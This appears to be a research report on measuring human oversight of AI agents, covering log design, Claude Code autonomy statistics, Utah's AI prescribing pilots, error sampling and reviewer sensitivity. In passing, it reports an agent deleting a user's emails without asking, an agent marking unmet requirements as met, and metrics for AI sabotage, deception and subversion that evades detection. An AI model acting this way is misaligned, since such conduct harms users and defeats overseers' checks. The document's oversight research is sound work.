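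Measures that count available options, such as Braun and colleagues', can include powers that nobody has used. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar measure for cars, robots and pedestrians that share a space. It compares the collision-free movements a robot leaves open to a pedestrian with those the pedestrian would have had if the robot had behaved as expected. If expected behaviour would leave 100 equally sized sets of movements and the robot leaves 40, the robot's score is (100 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.6.

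This measure's score depends on what the assessor considers expected behaviour, and George and colleagues show that changing that norm can turn a positive score negative. If two robots each block all of the pedestrian's options, both can score 0, because removing only one wouldn't free the pedestrian. Like Braun and colleagues', the measure doesn't account for what people know. It would also need a lot of adapting for the insurer, where the important options are actions such as opening a file or pausing a queue.

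People seem to consider their options when they judge their own responsibility. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, the number of actions overseers could choose from affected how morally responsible they felt, but did not significantly affect how responsible they held the system's developer.

### Judging a single decision

The human share is an average over many decisions, so it can be a poor measure of the human's part in one bad outcome. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli cheese factory where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor sends the alert while there is still milk in the tank. If the operator starts the cleaning, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking the tank first takes 15 minutes and,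 if the tank is empty, costs 750 shekels in lost production.

The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that nine times out of ten they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. In that case, going to look wastes about 748 shekels on average, while obeying the alert costs about 11. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a share of 0.

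Douer and colleagues told five employees a story about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, a production worker and two senior managers held the person fully responsible. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to blame others more than oneself, though they describe the answers as anecdotal.

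The managers may also have had a point. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor said the operator could have called to ask. The calculation includes only two options, obeying the alert and going to look. If a call cost less than 11 shekels and reliably settled the matter, calling would be the best response to a suspicious alert, and an operator who did so would no longer have a share of exactly 0.

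*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later added two scores for a single past decision in which the person had the final say. The first estimates how much of the evidence came from the person. It uses three estimates of the probability that something is wrong, based on the system's information alone, the person's observations alone, and both together.

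person's share of the evidence = *s* ÷ (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the distance between the combined estimate and the system's, and *h* is the distance between the combined estimate and the person's. The distance runs from 0 for identical estimates to 1 for estimates with nothing in common. The second score measures how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available action.

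In their example, a system's warning alone implies a 72% chance of a real problem. The person's own observation alone implies 1%, and the two together give 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person supplied 79% of the evidence. The person ignores the warning, a decision that gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness, but the problem turns out to be real. An investigator who looked only at the outcome would probably blame the person, even though they had made the best decision available.

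The first score also distinguishes careful agreement from rubber-stamping. If a reviewer's own reading of a file leads to the same estimate as the agent's information, the reviewer's share of the evidence is 0.5. A clerk who never opened the file gets 0, because all of their evidence came from the agent. But to calculate the score, the investigator needs to know what the person observed, perhaps from a log of the documents they opened. The score also assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly, so a reviewer who opened a file but ignored it could still get credit.

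The score for reasonableness is easier to manipulate. It is *e* raised to the chosen action's expected payoff, divided by *e* raised to the best action's, so it depends on the unit the investigator uses for payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the second-best action scores 78%. If the same payoffs were expressed in a unit a tenth of the size, every number would be ten times as large and that action would score about 9%. The investigator should therefore choose the unit before looking at the case.

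## Tracking how the division changes over months

The insurer's figures for months 1 and 12 show that coverage fell from 100% to 10%, but they don't show when or why. A manager may have changed one setting in month 6, or coverage may have slipped a little every month without anyone deciding to reduce it. To find out, the insurer would have to repeat the measurements at regular intervals, using the same definitions each time.

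### What to log

For the claims agent, a useful log would record:

- every decision, with the time, the type of claim, whether a person saw it before it took effect, and whether that person changed it
- every pause, shutdown and takeover, including drills
- every standing permission, such as a rule that lets the agent pay small claims without asking, with its start and end dates
- every change to the agent, its default settings or the staff who supervise it
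- the results of checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody reviewed at the time

Standing permissions are easy to overlook because the person's decision is recorded only once, when they grant the permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule granting such a permission by June 2026, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A log of approvals alone would show these users approving fewer commands, but not that an earlier decision was the reason.

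The random sample matters because the number of interventions depends on the agent's mistakes as well as on people's attention. The insurer's reviewers change 50 recommendations a week in month 1 and 20 in month 12. The agent still makes 50 errors a week, and reviewers correct 30% of them, down from 60%, so the drop in interventions doesn't mean the agent has become more accurate.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

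Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from Claude Code and from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude models. The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. Anthropic couldn't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it assessed each one in isolation and couldn't measure how long an agent ran. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but these came from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

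| Measure | What Anthropic compared | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Median turn | The same months | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 | About 20% | Over 40% |
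| Turns that the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users | 5% | About 9% |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | Simple and highly complex tasks | 87% | 67% |

Only the first three measures compare dates. The auto-approval and interruption measures compare users with different amounts of experience, and the last measure compares tasks, so none of those three shows that users as a whole changed over the period. Anthropic also checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude's labels sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper limits.

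Claude also scored each tool call for autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Restaurant bookings and small code edits scored 3 to 4, cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7, and routine checks that a system was still running scored 8.0. Those checks scored only 1.1 on a separate risk scale, so a high autonomy score doesn't necessarily mean high risk.

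Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and recommends using the scores to compare actions with one another, which makes them awkward for tracking change over time. If a newer model did the scoring later, the average could change even if the agents had not. An assessor could check for this by having both models score the same old calls.

### Which percentile to watch

A 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes means that 999 turns in 1,000 are shorter than that. In Claude Code, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, but the longest turns nearly doubled in length. A manager who charted only the median would have missed this increase, even though the longest turns are when an agent can do the most before anyone checks its work.

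Extreme percentiles also depend on who is using the product. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as The Decoder noted. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holidays to more tightly defined work. The rise to 45 minutes therefore ends near a peak, so a chart that stopped in early January would look more dramatic than one that continued.

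Smaller organisations don't have enough data to copy this method. With 1,000 claims a week, the insurer's 99.9th percentile would depend on one or two claims. The insurer could instead report the longest period each week in which the agent ran with nobody on duty to pause it. If the only supervisor works from nine to five on weekdays, each week has four gaps of 16 hours and one of 64. The median gap is 16 hours, which doesn't reflect the weekend gap, when the agent settles about 340 claims.

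An assessor should count actions as well as minutes, because a faster agent does more in the same time. Anthropic says one of its models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. The length of a turn also shouldn't go on the same chart as the evaluator METR's time horizons, which describe how hard tasks are, not how long the model runs. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

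Comparing companies is even harder. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also focuses on the longest turns and links them to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, but its data come from Claude Code too. OpenAI's count of agent workdays doesn't cover interventions.

### Changed behaviour or a changed mix

A measure of control can change because people behave differently, or because the users or tasks are different. Suppose that in month 12, the insurer receives 800 car claims a week, of which reviewers read 5%, and 200 home claims, of which they read 30%. They read 40 + 60 = 100 of the 1,000 claims, so coverage is 10%. A storm then doubles home claims to 400, while car claims happen to fall to 600.

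| | Car claims read | Home claims read | Measured coverage | Coverage with the month 12 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 5% of 800 | 30% of 200 | 10% | 10% |
| After the storm, if reviewers' habits stay the same | 5% of 600 | 30% of 400 | 15% | 10% |
| After the storm, if reviewers read less | 4% of 600 | 20% of 400 | 10.4% | 7.2% |

Coverage appears to improve if reviewers' habits stay the same, and appears steady if they read a smaller share of both types of claim. The assessor calculates the last column by applying the new reading rates to the old mix, so 4% of 800 plus 20% of 200 gives 72 claims. The insurer should report both columns, because measured coverage still describes what happened to that week's claimants.

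Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Any trend in turn length or interruptions over the same months could partly reflect this change in the mix of work.

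That study also shows how to adjust for the mix. In a typical session, users whom Claude rated as novices at the task triggered about 5 actions per prompt, and experts about 12. Anthropic then used a regression, a statistical method that in effect compares sessions alike in other respects, to account for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. After this adjustment, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140% between novices and experts. Most of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the other factors, though experts still let the agent do more per prompt.

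The mix of users is a particular problem for the auto-approval figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool this heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do, and 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Following the same people from their first session would avoid this problem.

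### Active monitoring or habit

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require approval for every action, and says the aim should be to let people monitor and intervene effectively. The best evidence for a change of strategy is the rise in interruptions, since users who had merely stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less often.

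Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations for the interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also made new users approve each action, which gave them less reason to interrupt.

The unit may matter too. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall. For example, if new users' turns averaged 5 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 12, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns would mean going from one interruption per 100 actions to one per 133. (Those averages are for novices and experts at a task, who aren't necessarily new or experienced users of Claude Code.)

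Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 19% to users who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An assessor should log these stops separately from interruptions, because the stops depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Summer Yue's agent, for example, deleted her emails without stopping to ask.

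The main rival explanation for auto-approval is habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The 97% approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, the share who blocked a planted dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published these results while replacing human approval with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

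Surveys of other developers also suggest that attention is a problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of respondents said their attention to what agents were doing was limited or had declined over time. One participant often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they had approved code they didn't fully understand. These self-reports don't establish a cause, but they suggest that monitoring can be tiring in much the same way as approving.

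There is fairly strong evidence that people become careless when they approve actions repeatedly, so users who stop doing so may not lose much protection. Whether they actively monitor the AI instead is less well supported, because an interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes went unnoticed. The fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff is ambiguous for the same reason. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct, but they could also have been watching less closely.

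The auto-approval series will be difficult to extend past 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. A continuous chart could show a jump in sessions without human approval, even though many users had made no new decision. An assessor should mark the date and start a new series.

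### Utah's planned reduction

Oversight can also decrease according to a plan. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

| Stage | Physician's review | Coverage | What the physician can still do |
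|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out | 100% | Override it |
| Up to the 500th | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it | 0% | Correct it afterwards |
| After that | A weekly sample, after the AI has issued it | 0% | Correct the errors found in the sample |

The physician loses the power to override at the 101st patient, but a physician still reviews every case through the 500th. Someone who recorded only whether a physician reviewed each case would date the change to the 501st patient.

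Published accounts differ on when the second stage ends. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about the next 500 patients, so it would end at about the 600th patient. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, refers to the first 500 prescriptions, and one patient could receive several. A schedule should therefore state what it counts and whether each number is a running total.

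The main advantage of a planned reduction is that it leaves a record of what everybody agreed to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and requires the company to follow its written safety protocol. All parties must sign any change to that protocol. The company also sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes. At the insurer, by contrast, coverage fell to 10% without anyone having to sign anything.

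But the number of patients treated does not show that an AI is safe. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and it must demonstrate consistent safety before physicians move from reviewing renewals in advance to reviewing them afterwards (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Those two stages cover 250 and 1,000 patients, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results generally agreed with physicians' judgment, but that the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data.

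The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to this kind of design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". Whether occasional review is acceptable depends partly on what the reviewers can find.

### What a sample can find

If a proportion *p* of decisions are wrong and somebody checks *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

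With an error rate of 1%, the chance that 50 cases are all correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of finding at least one error.

| Error rate | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Even if physicians found nothing wrong in Nolla's first 100 cases, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. (After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.) Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases could reveal much rarer errors, provided the test cases resembled real patients and somebody checked the answers properly.

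The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, a 1% error rate looks like 0.5%, and the chance of finding an error in 300 cases drops from 95% to 78%. Detecting a change in the error rate is harder still. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing at least one error in a weekly sample of 50 would rise from 39% to 64%, so a week with no errors or only one would be weak evidence either way. The assessor would have to combine many weeks of samples, while the AI kept working.

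At the insurer, 30 of the 900 claims that the agent settles alone each week are wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain at least one of these errors more than 80% of the time. At 6 minutes a claim, checking the sample would take 5 hours a week, compared with 90 hours for all 900. The other 850 claims would still go unread, so the sample mainly serves to estimate the error rate.

The sample also has to be random. The 100 claims that the agent sends to reviewers aren't a random sample, because the agent chose them. Its error rate is 20% on those claims and only 3.3% on the rest.

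### Metrics for automated AI research

AI companies face the same measurement problem when they use AI to develop AI. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated this work and whether human oversight is keeping up.

| Metric | What to record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI's scores on research tasks | Tests leave out much of real research |
| 2. Team comparisons | Performance of people, AI, and both together | Results depend on the people's skill |
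| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage by an AI that oversight catches | Doesn't show whether an AI would try it unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Signs of deception or sabotage in tests | Models may recognise a test |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Has many possible causes |
| 6. Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much time it saves them | Subjective |
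| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and who oversaw it | Staff may understate it |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, directing AI and reviewing its work | Doesn't capture mental effort |
| 9. Retrospectives | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Some defects never come to light |
| 10. Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real work | AI may evade detection |
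| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Also depends on budgets and strategy |
| 12. Use of computing | Division between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies may use different categories |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Also rises with bigger training runs |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do, and what human review each action needs | Practice may differ from policy |

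Several of these mainly measure automation. A rising capital share, for instance, doesn't show whether anybody is checking the AI's work. Chan and colleagues distinguish between the ability to oversee, the oversight people actually carry out, and the oversight the work needs. Headcount is relevant to the ability to oversee, time spent reviewing to the oversight carried out, and subversion incidents to the oversight needed. To estimate its oversight gap, a company needs to know how much oversight is carried out and how much is needed.

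Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap directly, but they need careful interpretation. In month 12, 10% of the decisions the insurer's reviewers handled were wrong, compared with 3.3% of those the agent made alone, because the agent sends the reviewers the hardest claims. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning similar claims to the reviewers or to the agent alone.

Some of these metrics are harder to collect than others. Companies already record headcount and spending, but to track defects they need a system that labels which work AI produced and how closely someone reviewed it. Some of the results are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but they would struggle to check most of the other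 metrics.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, so a worrying trend may appear only after much of the work has been automated. Permission lists can give earlier warning if companies enforce them, because somebody has to change the list before the AI can take a new kind of action without review. The insurer could have kept such a list from month 1, with a date and a name beside each type of claim the agent was allowed to settle alone.

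## Testing whether overseers catch and correct errors

The override rate, the share of an AI's recommendations that people change, is easy to calculate from a log but hard to interpret. Suppose the insurer's reviewers changed 2% of the agent's recommendations. The agent might be wrong 2% of the time, with reviewers who catch every error, or wrong 10% of the time, with reviewers who catch one error in five. In the second case, 8% of claimants get a wrong decision. A high rate is also ambiguous, since the reviewers may be correcting a bad agent's errors or overturning a good agent's correct recommendations.

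The rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones they change. To calculate either rate, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong without relying on the reviewers' verdicts.

### Sensitivity and threshold

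Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on how radar operators tell a blip from noise, distinguishes how well people detect errors from how readily they act. The first is their sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who changes 84% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones has a d′ of about 2. One who changes both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

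The second quantity is the threshold, or how suspicious a recommendation has to look before the reviewer overrides it. A common measure is the negative of the average of the two z values. A higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 50 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 15 |
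| Correct recommendations changed | 20 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.21 |
| Threshold | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Share of all the agent's errors corrected | 60% | 30% |

The override rate quadruples, but the reviewers are about as good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones as before. Much of the increase occurs because one recommendation in five is now wrong, up from one in twenty. With their month 1 hit and false alarm rates, the reviewers would have overridden about 14% of the month 12 claims. The rest of the increase comes from a lower threshold for overriding, which makes sense when errors are more common.

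The number of errors corrected each week fell from 30 to 15, because 30 of the agent's 50 errors no longer reach a reviewer. Even perfect reviewers could correct only 20. But the hit rate rose, so a manager who saw only that figure would think oversight had improved. An assessor should therefore report two hit rates, one for errors in the claims that people review and one for all the agent's errors.

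The similar values of d′ don't prove that the reviewers have kept their skill, either. In month 12 they get harder claims but have 20 minutes for each instead of 6. To find out whether their skill has declined, the insurer would have to give them comparable claims and the same time for each. It would also need more than a week of data, since 15 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true hit rate from about 50% to 90%.

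A higher hit rate is not always better. In month 1, the reviewers leave 20 errors in place and add 20 of their own. If they kept the same sensitivity but raised their threshold to the level that minimises wrong decisions, they would correct fewer errors, about 22, but spoil only about 7 correct recommendations, leaving 35 wrong decisions instead of 40. This assumes that the suspiciousness of right and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width. A low threshold may still be better if missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

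Sensitivity (d′) also shows a difference between reviewers that the human share does not. The human share was 0.29 both for careful reviewers and for a reviewer who changed 50 recommendations at random, but d′ was 2.29 for the careful reviewers and 0 for the random one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker's conceptual paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) applies this theory to oversight and extends it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Its most practical point is that assessors must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and false alarms for unfairness. If one assessor thinks an insurer should ignore a claimant's postcode and another thinks postcodes are legitimate evidence of risk, one could score an override as a hit and the other could score it as a false alarm. Langer and colleagues also describe how features of the task, the system and the person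 can affect sensitivity and threshold separately. For instance, training might make reviewers better at spotting errors, while having to fill in a form after every override might only make them more reluctant to act.

### Planting known errors

The insurer rarely learns which recommendations were wrong, so the most direct test is to plant some errors and see what the reviewers do. The assessor could proceed as follows:

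1. Experienced claims handlers agree on the right decision for a set of past claims.
2. The assessor gives some of these claims a wrong recommendation, imitating mistakes the agent really makes, and leaves the others correct.
3. The claims go into the ordinary queue unmarked, with a block that prevents any test decision from reaching a claimant.
4. The assessor records whether the reviewer noticed each error, whether the correction was right, and how long it took.
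5. The assessor calculates both rates and reports their margins of error. With 50 planted errors, a hit rate of 60% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people supervising a coding agent would catch its errors. Each person had six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. One of these defects was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

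Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
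| Participant then fixed it | 26 (2 more fixed theirs by other routes) |

In most failures, therefore, participants checked the code in some way before approving it. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. To find the billing defect by testing, they had to try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. A log showing that a reviewer ran a test would count as evidence of oversight whether the test was generic or could reveal the defect.

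Participants' own assessments would not have revealed the problem. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer choosing reviewers should therefore probably value knowledge of claims over familiarity with the agent.

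The result depends heavily on which errors the assessor plants. In the same experiment, participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task, a difference in difficulty that Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed during their pilot. A company could get a good score by planting easy errors, so the score means little without a description of the errors and how the assessor chose them.

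People also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the insurer should still expect its reviewers to do better during an announced test than during routine work.

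Task order may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is a reason to vary the order of planted errors, but not firm evidence of how quickly vigilance fades.

Finally, planting too many errors makes a test less like the real job. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, a much higher proportion than the insurer's reviewers would meet. When errors are common, people have good reason to lower their threshold for flagging one, which raises the hit rate. A test in which 20% of recommendations are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch if only 5% were wrong.

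Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on interfaces designed to manipulate users, in which participants did some tasks alone and supervised an agent in others. The researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about, and they used the best agent from an earlier round of tests so that people wouldn't look like good overseers merely because the agent was obviously weak. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight still use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and research on how people oversee AI in their real work is only beginning.

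### When a better interface raises only confidence

Overall accuracy can be as misleading as an override rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The original interface listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface.

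| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. They show that the small gain in accuracy, which the researchers don't consider meaningful, came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they missed one. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent assessed as met, even if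 it wasn't.

With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement or decline. But it is a good reason to measure the hit rate directly before buying an interface that reviewers say they like.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, is a common explanation for failures of oversight. But people can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm.

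For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre led the study. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

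About a third of the professionals got no AI advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The generic AI shifted their choices towards men and Germans, while the fair AI reduced their gender bias but not their nationality bias.

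Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They partly used their discretion to favor applicants they already preferred, such as those of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

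That label fits the low rate of agreement, but the discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. An assessor who looked only at the override rate would have seen professionals often overruling the AI and might have called them independent. The experiment also shows that whether an override counts as a correction depends on the standard used. Replacing a man recommended by the generic AI with a woman might be a correction if the aim is equal treatment, but an error if the aim is to predict who will do the most sums.

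HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment that points more towards automation bias. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral or racially biased AI advice. When the advice was biased, their choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the advice to base their choices on. The two experiments suggest that an assessor can't assume which way a group of reviewers will err.

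*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on how people and AI perform together. It collects 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
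| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in their collection illustrates the last two rows. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In signal detection terms, such people would have the sensitivity needed to override the AI usefully.

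This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff. Sterz and colleagues note the irony of having a system overseen by the people whose imperfections it is meant to overcome. However, the results varied widely between experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's agents. An insurer could run the same comparison on its own claims. It already has figures for the agent alone (95% right) and for the agent with its month 1 reviewers (96%), but it would still need to measure the reviewers alone.

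### Can better design repair oversight?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such findings undermine many existing rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. In Green's view, the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

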